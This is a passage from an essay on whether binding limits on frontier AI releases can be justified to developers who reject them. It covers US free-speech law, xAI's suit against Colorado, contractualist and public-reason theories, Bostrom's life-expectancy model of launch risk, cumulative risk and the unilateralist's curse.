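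In the United States, this is also a constitutional argument, because the First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with it, but not the model's weights.

Opponents of binding limits start from a case that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, brought in the 1990s. The government required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle, and he argued that the rule stopped him from teaching and publishing his own research. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. But the case never produced a binding precedent, and courts have since considered how much software expresses ideas and how much it performs a function. A model's weights perform a function, and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks.

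A model might need a licence even if it counts as speech. American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official permits it, but they accept some administrative licensing if it has safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a court. Mark and Scher expect a licence for releasing models to survive a legal challenge if it has similar safeguards. An order to wait until an agency is satisfied, with no deadline and no appeal, would be much harder to defend in court.

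Secrecy rules for AI research would face a harder legal test than licences. Courts presume that a ban on publishing particular information is unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A disputed 1-in-1,000 chance of a future disaster would probably not qualify. Mark and Scher support classifying some AI research and cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but they concede that the government would have to convince a court that misaligned AI meets this test. They add that agencies would need new powers from Congress to impose either licences or secrecy. Both want to constrain dangerous AI, and Scher helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence, so their optimism about licences calls for more caution than their doubts about secrecy.

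The First Amendment therefore allows a properly designed limit on releases, and so does the moral argument for free speech. That argument is for protecting people's freedom to hold and express opinions, and a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

A law about opinions would be more vulnerable, and xAI says that Colorado passed one. Senate Bill 24-205, signed in 2024, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Each violation could cost up to $20,000. The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

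xAI argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, that the exemption reveals the state's political views and that the law would force the company's chatbot, Grok, to adopt them. Compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" Grok, in words quoted by National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI also says the law left key terms undefined and regulated work done entirely outside Colorado, where the company has no offices. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, notes that xAI also sued on behalf of Grok's users, who it says have a right to receive information.

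The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later a magistrate judge ordered Colorado not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. The order was a limited victory for xAI, because Colorado had agreed to the pause and the judge decided none of the constitutional claims.

Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a narrower one, based mainly on notices to consumers, that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement drops many of the provisions xAI attacked and may make some or all of its claims moot. The pause also covers the new law. xAI has 28 days to request its injunction once the state adopts final rules, and Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed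 rules for 26 October. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, shows no such request and no ruling on the merits.

xAI has brought similar cases elsewhere. In late 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. In July 2026 it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people. A judge refused to suspend that ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed.

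Even if xAI completely defeated Colorado's original law, that would decide little about laws meant to prevent catastrophe, because requiring a developer to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons takes no side on racial justice. xAI's objections to compulsory disclosure could matter more, since California's frontier law and others like it consist largely of disclosure requirements. Still, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of Europe's code of practice and refused the other two, so it seems to treat rules against catastrophe differently from other rules.

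xAI's complaint also contains an argument that its opponents could use. It warns that whoever owns or aligns the dominant models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". That is a reason to keep Colorado from dictating Grok's answers, but it's equally a reason to worry about xAI's own power over them.

### Altman on accepting "some bad things"

Altman made his remark about accepting "some bad things happening" on a Politico podcast in October 2026, when the interviewer asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. Amodei has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a model's release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Altman said he would not severely restrict access to guarantee that there were no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude"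 more good than harm with AI. He thinks shutting people out of the technology would be a disaster of its own. Infostart adds that he objected to a single San Francisco laboratory holding the technology and handing out its benefits.

Altman also set a limit that many accounts of the remark left out. He would accept risks that are bounded and understood, but not "the really catastrophic risk". With that limit, the remark is a good argument against trying to prevent every scam, since nobody bans telephones to stop telephone fraud. It does little to justify a developer going ahead when evaluators warn of mass deaths. Altman could answer that a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 is small enough to accept, but then the dispute is again about whose estimate to use. OpenAI's position on legislation fits this narrower reading of his remark. In August it backed California's disclosure law and asked the state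 to extend it to cover monitoring models during development.

Hiltzik replies that people like Altman should not decide how to balance the harm against the benefits. This is fair even if Altman has the balance right, because the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit. Supporters of faster development can also make the case for its benefits more precisely than Altman did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has calculated how much risk those benefits might be worth.

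### Rivals who will not stop

Infostart reports that Trump rejects proposed limits, saying they would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. Ball shares the concern, writing that "every month matters" in AI development and that a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month.

This argument counts against long delays that only American companies must observe. It is much weaker against short ones. Anthropic judged that it could postpone training by six weeks without any promise from its rivals. A country can also apply its rules to every company that sells there, as the European Union does. If the United States did the same, a Chinese developer with American customers would have to pass the same tests as OpenAI. Such a rule would not cover a model that a Chinese company sells only at home, or one whose weights anyone can download.

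Suppose a Chinese company will publish an equally capable model next month whatever an American developer does. If the danger is that a terrorist will use such a model to make a pathogen, holding back the American model protects people for only a month. After that, the terrorist can use the Chinese model, so releasing the American one adds little risk. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each company adds a separate risk. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its model, the chance that at least one does is almost 1 in 500, so stopping one developer would still cut the danger roughly in half.

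## Must a rule be justifiable to the developer who rejects it?

In early 2025, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, asked Matthew Barnett, "Who gave AI labs the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people?" Barnett had argued that faster AI progress could save many people now alive, including members of his own family. The thread, *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, began with a student's complaint that the effective altruism movement was too friendly to companies such as Anthropic. Barnett later mentioned in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he had cofounded an AI startup.

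Barnett replied that, for a moral subjectivist, every moral decision depends on what individuals find acceptable. He doubted that an objective morality exists. Even if it does, he didn't see why he should follow it instead of his own moral preferences, especially if his own seemed more humane. The questioner backed down, explaining that the criticism had been deontological, meaning that it treated some acts as wrong even when they do more good than harm.

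The questioner gave up too soon. An objecting developer could borrow Barnett's reply, but would need three separate claims to turn it into a case against regulation:

- No moral standard is true independently of people's attitudes.
- A moral standard gives people a reason to act only if it connects with something they care about.
- It is wrong to force people to follow a standard that gives them no such reason.

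Barnett leans towards the claim about truth, and his doubt about why he should follow an objective morality suggests some sympathy with the claim about reasons. He said nothing about force, so someone could agree with everything he said and still support binding limits.

### If morality is subjective

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, defends moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Birnbaum (2025), in *Morality Isn't Objective*, replies that this view is implausible. Sharon Street gives a well-known argument for Birnbaum's side in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection favored moral feelings that helped our ancestors leave descendants, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those feelings also matched independent truths. Realists answer that reasoning can correct our instincts about morality,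 as it has corrected our instincts about physics. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it.

Limits on developers can be justified before philosophers agree on the nature of morality. An external standard has to apply whether or not the developer accepts it, but it can still depend on human attitudes or conventions. Tax law, for example, is a human invention that applies even to people who despise it. Likewise, someone who thinks morality expresses human attitudes can condemn a reckless release even if the company sees nothing wrong with it.

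Subjectivism also doesn't protect the developer from other people's attitudes. *Subjectivism and moral authority* compares a person who values love and joy with Clippy, an imagined AI that values only making paperclips. Each can call the other's aims bad from its own point of view, but if we set both points of view aside, nothing in reality favours either set of aims. The same is true of a developer that wants to release its model and a public that wants to stop it. If the developer can go ahead without anyone giving it the right to, the public can interfere on the same basis.

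Subjectivism doesn't favour tolerance, though many people assume it does. *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible* explains why, using the example of letting other adults choose their own clothes. Relativism (here, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a person's attitudes) supports my intolerance if I happen to hate that freedom, just as it supports my approval if I happen to approve of it.

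A subjectivist developer can still complain that its opponents are betraying their own values, for instance when a government that claims to value equal treatment restrains only the companies that criticise it. This complaint could be very effective, but it works because the government holds those values. If the public sincerely prefers safety to the developer's freedom, a thorough subjectivist can protest and resist, but has no grounds for saying that the public is mistaken.

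Scepticism may also deprive the developer of some arguments it needs. Terence Cuneo argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that the usual objections to moral facts apply equally to facts about what we ought to believe. If he is right, a developer that rejects all objective standards can't consistently say that the evaluators ought to have given its test results more weight. Sceptics about morality often try to exempt standards of evidence from their scepticism, and perhaps they can, but they then need to explain why evidence is different.

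### Williams on reasons

Bernard Williams gave the claim about reasons its best-known defence in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He held that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from motives you already have, including your loyalties and principles as well as your desires. In one of his examples, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because his forefathers were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, the family is wrong to say that Owen has a reason to enlist if nothing he cares about would lead him to do so after clear thinking.

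People can still be wrong about what they have reason to do. Williams also described a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. The developer in the release example may be making a similar mistake. It doesn't want to kill anyone, and it intends to release the model because it thinks mass harm is extremely unlikely. If the evaluators are right, it already has a reason to wait but doesn't know it.

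A company that did not care about strangers' deaths might have no such reason. But a large enough fine would give it one, because it cares about money. Other people could also still criticise it. In "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989), Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to stop. We may not be able to say he has a reason to be kinder, but we can still call him brutal and selfish.

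Williams's theory doesn't make it wrong to restrain the husband. It concerns his reasons, and his wife and her neighbours have reasons of their own. Householders can lock the door without first finding out whether a burglar cares about property. To get from Williams to a ban on coercion, the developer would have to add the moral principle that nobody may force people to do what they have no reason to do. If moral principles bind only those who care about them, this one won't bind a regulator that doesn't care about it.

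*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), published after Williams's death, argues that a state must offer each person it rules a justification of its power, because otherwise it is merely the stronger party. Williams did not require everyone to accept the justification, though other philosophers have set stricter requirements.

### Scanlon: whose complaint is stronger?

A developer can accept that morality is real and that killing people is wrong, and still object that nobody may impose a rule on it for reasons it could reasonably reject. This objection is more serious than scepticism about morality because it appeals to respect. If we force people to follow a rule but can't give them a reason they could accept, we seem to be managing them instead of treating them as equals who can think for themselves.

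In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a principle can be reasonably rejected, he compares the objections that individuals could raise to it with those that other individuals could raise to the alternatives. The developer's actual refusal therefore doesn't determine whether a rule is justified, and neither does a guess about what it would agree to if better informed.

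If a million shareholders bear the $2 billion cost of waiting equally, each loses $2,000. The risk of a disaster that kills a million people at random came to only about $1.60 per person, using the evaluators' estimate and the official value of a life. The shareholder therefore has the stronger complaint if complaints are judged in advance, but a person who dies has a far stronger one if they are judged by outcomes. Contractualists, the philosophers in Scanlon's tradition, disagree about which comparison to make. They need not choose if the disaster would kill everybody, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth $13,000 on the same scale, so both comparisons favor the person at risk.

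But Scanlon's test applies to general principles, not to single decisions. The developer needs a principle such as "every developer may release a model when its own estimate of the risk is low enough". The people at risk have good grounds to reject that principle, because it would repeatedly expose them to the mistakes of the most optimistic company. The developer probably can't reasonably reject a 60-day wait for outside tests, because its objection is mostly that the wait would cost money. An indefinite ban is harder to defend, because patients who might have benefited from the model could object to it too.

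Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that this kind of test explains anything. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she wrote that she couldn't believe that what makes torturing babies for fun wrong is that principles nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. It seems more natural to say we reject principles that allow torture because torture is wrong. If she is right, we could ask directly whether the developer may impose the risk and skip the question of what it could reject. Scanlon's comparison would still help us check whether we had overlooked the developer's side.

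### Rawls: reasons for reasonable citizens

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls addressed political power rather than right and wrong in general. He argued that citizens may use this power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them could reasonably be expected to endorse. He limited this requirement to reasonable citizens, who offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept the "burdens of judgment", meaning that honest and careful people can reach different conclusions because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and lives differ.

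Rawls applied his requirement mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so an ordinary testing law might not fall under it. If it does, the law's aim is easy to defend, since every reasonable citizen has an interest in staying alive. The risk estimate is harder to defend, because Rawls wanted citizens to rely on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. For a disaster that has never happened, both the figure of 1 in 1,000 and the developer's figure are controversial.

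Rawls expected such deadlocks. When reasonable citizens have given one another reasons they could all share and still disagree, they vote, and the result binds even those who think it mistaken. So if a legislature has required the developer to wait on an official estimate, the developer must wait. It can fairly complain if the legislature acted for a reason that other citizens could not share, such as a religious belief that thinking machines are blasphemous.

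### Gaus: everyone's own reasons count

Gerald Gaus thought Rawls made justification too easy. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he allowed people to judge a rule by their own values, including religious and economic ones that others don't share. A rule has authority over them only if each of them, after a respectable amount of thought, would have sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule on the matter.

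Suppose a company executive and a person at risk rank four options as follows, after thinking carefully:

| Rank | Executive | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Reporting only | 60-day wait |
| **2** | No rule | Indefinite ban |
| **3** | 60-day wait | Reporting only |
| **4** | Indefinite ban | No rule |

The reporting rule is the only one that both the executive and the other person prefer to no rule. Gaus would therefore accept it and reject the wait, even though the wait is the other person's first choice. If the executive came to prefer the wait to no rule, perhaps because it would also hold back rivals, both rules would be acceptable and society could choose between them.

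The table ranks an executive's preferences rather than a company's because Gaus's theory is about persons, and a corporation has no convictions to respect. This doesn't answer the objection, because Barnett, or a doctor who believes that delay will lead to patients' deaths, might rank the options the same way without having any stake in the developer.

Gaus's theory gives objectors far more power than Scanlon's or Rawls's does. Scanlon would let a strong complaint defeat a weak one, and Rawls would let a majority of reasonable citizens decide. For Gaus, one thoughtful person's considered preference for no rule is enough to block one, however strongly everyone else wants protection.

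This result depends on treating "no rule" as neutral. Suppose the person at risk sits in the road outside the data centre and the police carry them away. The police are enforcing the company's property rights, which are also coercive rules, and the protester might prefer no such rule to one that protects this release. Gaus could reply that almost everyone, including the protester, is better off with property rights than without them. This is true of property rights as a whole, but much less obvious for a right to release a model that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk. Whether the developer or the protester holds the veto therefore depends on how finely we divide the law before we ask people to judge it. Gaus's defenders need a principled way to divide it that doesn't just favour whoever wants to act.

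### What makes an objection reasonable

Scanlon's and Rawls's accounts both depend heavily on the word "reasonable", so it matters what a developer must do to count as reasonable. A developer may dispute the evidence or the values behind a rule, or its objection may amount to a refusal to consider other people at all.

Objections about evidence are reasonable when they give other people something to check. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that emerged, so halting AI development would mostly interrupt this learning. Others can check this against history. Wide use did make flying safer, but regulators also certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, so learning from use is compatible with testing before release. A commenter,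 titotal, replied that society finds it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. Barnett's argument may hold despite both points, and a regulator ought to answer arguments of this kind. By contrast, a regulator has nothing to answer when a developer says its tests show the model is safe but refuses to let anyone see them.

A reasonable objection about evidence doesn't entitle the developer to act on its own estimate, since the evaluators may be reasonable too.

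Estimates of risk sometimes obscure disputes about values. Barnett has put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at around 1%, but he counts AI systems as intelligent life, so the figure doesn't cover a scenario in which AI kills every human and builds its own civilisation. He agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the people now alive. They have no reason to find the 1% figure reassuring, because it leaves out an outcome in which they all die.

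Barnett's disagreement with some advocates of delay is also partly about values. Bostrom once argued that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs saving billions of lives sooner, because humanity might eventually spread through space and number more than 10²³ people. Barnett gives little weight to such distant consequences, partly because he thinks nobody can predict them. A reasonable person could take either side, so a law that rested only on those future people would be hard to justify to him. But the evaluators' warning in the release example is about people alive now, whose deaths Barnett also wants to prevent. He has written that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

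Lawmakers can therefore make a limit easier to justify by choosing their grounds carefully. They can require a 60-day test without winning an argument about the next billion years, and they shouldn't rely on such an argument if the danger to living people is enough to justify the test.

A developer that refuses to weigh other people's claims is in a much weaker position. If it says that the risk to outsiders is not its concern, it is asking them to give weight to its interests while it gives none to theirs, and neither Scanlon nor Rawls would treat that as a reasonable objection. Most developers would not put it so bluntly, but one can ask them whether they would accept the same treatment. A company that wants to rely on its own estimate of the risk should be willing to let a rival release a model that the company's staff consider dangerous, as long as the rival is confident that the model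 is safe. If the company would ask the government to stop the rival, it has given up the principle that its own objection depends on.

Profit is a legitimate concern for a company to raise. A $2 billion loss is a good reason to ask for a shorter test, but a poor reason to refuse any test when other people's lives are at risk.

One danger is that officials will call every critic unreasonable. David Enoch argues in "Against Public Reason" (2015) that once a public reason theory excludes the unreasonable, it no longer justifies laws to everyone they bind, and its defenders must rely on their own view of who deserves a justification. Steven Wall's "Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?" (2002) raises a related problem. Many thoughtful people deny that laws must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, so the requirement seems to fail its own test.

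Defenders reply that the requirement is a condition on laws and doesn't have to apply to itself. That may save them from contradiction, but it doesn't refute Enoch's point that some moral judgment has to hold even against people who reject it. So the developer's rejection can't be decisive merely because it is sincere. Its reasons have to outweigh those of the people it puts at risk, or at least be good enough that overruling it requires a fair procedure.

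### What an overruled developer is owed

A developer that loses the argument can still demand an explanation that addresses its objection. If it submitted tests showing that the model gave no useful help with pathogens, the regulator should say whether it doubted the tests, found a danger they did not cover, or accepted them and still thought the remaining risk too high. Saying only that the evaluators disagree is not enough, because the developer already knows that. The explanation should also rely on reasons the developer can recognise as relevant, such as danger to the public, even if the developer weighs them differently.

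The developer should get a hearing before the decision, from someone who has not already promised the public a particular result. It should then be able to appeal to someone other than the official who ruled against it. The legal form of these protections is a question about enforcement, but the moral case for them is the same everywhere, because the developer may be right and often has evidence that nobody else has.

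Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, make a similar case for letting the public challenge AI companies. They argue that people disagree about what the public interest requires, so those with power should face challenges that can expose mistaken, exclusionary or arbitrary decisions. They say challengers need the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information.

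A frontier developer facing a regulator already has lawyers, trade groups and more information about its model than anyone else. The people at risk usually lack all three. The developer mainly needs the separation of powers, so that the agency that wrote the order doesn't also decide the appeal. If the developer can appeal against a decision to delay its model, those people should be able to challenge a decision to let it go ahead, with access to enough of the evidence to make the challenge worth bringing.

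## Can expected benefits make an imposed risk permissible?

A developer that gets a hearing will probably argue that delay also causes deaths. Suppose its new model would help doctors around the world save 20 extra lives a day. A 60-day wait would then mean 1,200 more deaths. The evaluators estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, so the wait can prevent at most 1,000 expected deaths. If only the number of lives matters, the developer should go ahead even if the evaluators are right about the danger.

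About 170,000 people die every day, so the model would only need to prevent one death in 8,500. The developer would have to show that the model could do this, and that doctors couldn't get the same help from models already on sale. If the developer showed both, anyone who still wanted it to wait would need a reason other than the number of expected deaths.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a much bolder version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Someone with severe heart disease can sensibly accept a high chance of dying on the operating table if survival would bring many healthy years. Similarly, everyone now alive is going to die, and superintelligence might cure diseases and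 reverse ageing.

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and mainly how long and how well they live. His earlier work, by contrast, focused mostly on future people.

In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it and L₁ the number they have left if it goes well. If it goes badly, with probability p, everyone dies at once. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − p) × L₁, which is greater than L₀ when

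p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He bases L₁ on the supposition that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an L₁ of roughly 1,400 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The break-even depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. How people value very long lives matters less. If each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the break-even falls only to about 93%.

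When a reader wrongly took Bostrom to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and that it ignores many important factors. He also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a price, because people die in the meantime at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. His formula implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

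(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | 50% |
| **5%** | 8.8 years | 32% |
| **20%** | 7.3 years | 10% |
| **50%** | 3.9 years | 3% |
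| **90%** | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits are justified when research progresses at a moderate pace. If it makes almost no progress, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, the work is finished soon.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In another version, researchers test the system as they go, and the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that such tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. A developer that intends to release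 the system regardless of the results does not meet this condition.

A risk of 1 in 1,000 is below every figure in the table's last column, so the formula would support releasing the developer's new model immediately if it would end ageing as soon as it came out. But the release example concerns an ordinary new model. Bostrom doubts that systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Delaying such a system by two months would postpone only the benefits it could deliver in those two months.

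Bostrom is also wary of government-imposed pauses. He worries that they could last too long, drive the work into military or secret programmes, or leave a stockpile of computing power that makes progress more explosive afterwards. He would prefer a leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions. He allows that a rule permitting deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he thinks sensible standards would be hard to write.

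### The patient has not agreed

A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. Häggström doesn't ask for unanimity, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

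When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help the patient make it. He said one can work out what would be good for people without settling who ought to choose. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that an objecting developer can't use the paper as permission, just as a surgeon doesn't gain the right to operate by calculating the odds.

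The developer can reply that delay is also imposed on people. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept the risk, and nobody asks them before holding the model back. This is the developer's best argument, and it makes long delays much harder to defend than short ones. But a hospital may refuse a dying patient an experimental treatment if its fumes could kill everyone else on the ward, because the patient can consent only to their own risk.

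Even among people now alive, the gains and losses would be unequal. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. For an 80-year-old who expects to live another 8 years, the break-even risk of death is 1 − 8/28, or 71%. For a 10-year-old who expects another 70, it is 1 − 70/90, or 22%. A launch with a 50% risk would raise the 80-year-old's remaining life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut the child's from 70 to 45. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. His argument challenges healthy, prosperous people who favour delay, but it assumes that the new medicine would reach the poor, which a developer could promise but hasn't yet shown.

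A footnote in the paper lets p stand for the share of humanity that dies as well as for the chance that everyone does. One reader noticed that, on the simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be no worse than a 97% risk that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing part of the population differently from letting technology proceed, even when the totals match, and that the benefits would be very unequally distributed. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that the model leaves out, as do defenders of people's rights against risk when they object to the developer's count of lives.

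### Future people and other values

Most people also care about what happens after their own deaths. A commenter objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another suggested assuming that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the row of the table where the risk falls by 5% a year, that small concession lengthens the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

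Bostrom told commenters that he would not endorse concern for existing people alone as the correct view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Häggström finds this too convenient and accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey (arguing for a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when challenged). Bostrom conceded to another critic that people might well quote the paper that way. A developer that quoted the 97% figure without the disclaimers would bear out the criticism.

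Häggström also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people close to death might answer differently. But if he is right, someone who relied on the life-expectancy calculation would have to say that most people misunderstand their own interests. That would be paternalism on a very large scale, with the developer deciding what is good for everyone else.

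Large benefits can still help to justify a risk, and it would be perverse to treat a vaccine and a new video game the same way. Benefits count most when they go to the people who bear the risk, when a short delay wouldn't make them safer to obtain, and when those people have had some say. Saving 20 lives a day may meet the first condition, but the developer still has to explain why it can't run the tests first.

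### A 2% risk, taken 35 times

Someone who accepts that benefits can justify some risk must still decide how much. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%.

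Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. His estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%, and he thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI* he jokes that he took the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might. The square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is about 2%, but this calculation isn't evidence of the actual risk.

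The Faust parameter is only the risk that Aaronson himself would accept. A 2% chance that everyone dies amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and other people may care less than he does about the answers to great questions. Häggström doesn't name his own figure but puts it well below the current risk, which he believes is in double digits. He points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody means 8,000 expected deaths. One in a million is the developer's own estimate in the release example, here applied to the worst possible disaster. Häggström doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

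A limit on each release also lets the total risk grow, as Häggström warned. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not by the 35th, when the chance of having avoided one is 0.98³⁵, or 49.3%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. If mass harm meant extinction, the risk of the release in our example would be above that limit by the evaluators' estimate and far below it by the developer's.

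The total risk depends heavily on how independent the models' risks are. If 35 models are so similar that they are either all safe or all dangerous, the total stays close to 2%, and each safe release is evidence that the next will be safe too. Earlier successes are less reassuring if each model is more capable than the last. The real situation is probably between these two cases, so a regulator would have to judge how different each new model is.

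The same problem affects limits on risk over time, because a limit that is tolerable for one company can allow an intolerable risk across the industry. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the risk each frontier company may run, for example at 1% a month. If five companies independently ran the full 1% every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

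### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers can each release a certain kind of model, and each honestly estimates whether releasing it would benefit the world. Their estimates contain random errors in both directions. Because a single release exposes everyone to the risk, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of the five. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

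Suppose a release would do harm equal to one standard deviation of a developer's error in estimating its effect. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single developer will wrongly approve the release about 16% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that all of them avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 58%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 82%.

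The unilateralist's curse doesn't require anyone to be greedy or careless. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought some over in 1859, reportedly expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Frontier developers also stand to profit from a release, so they probably err towards optimism, which makes the curse worse.

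Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence and take into account that others have considered the same question and held back. A developer that is keener on a release than everyone else has reason to doubt its judgment, just as the winner of an auction has reason to suspect that they overpaid. A group decision would help even more. If the release in the example needed approval from three of five developers, they would wrongly approve it only about 3% of the time.

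That figure holds only if their errors are independent. Developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so all five may overlook the same danger. The curse gives the developer in the release example a reason to trust its own figure less than if it alone had examined the model. The developer may still be right, since it may know things that the evaluators don't.

Developers could reply that the same problem arises in reverse when several regulators can each block a release. If the release would be beneficial by the same margin, then with five such regulators, at least one would wrongly block it about 58% of the time. This gives some force to OpenAI's complaint about separate state reviews, at least where those reviews can block a release.

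### Taxes and staged release

A government could leave the decision to the developer but charge it for the harm it does to others. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) examine whether this would work when the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. In their model, the developer can release a system to a limited number of users, learn something about its harms, and then decide whether to offer it to everyone.

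A tax equal to the actual damage works if both sides agree about the risk. If they disagree, it has the same weakness as liability, because an optimistic developer expects to pay too little.

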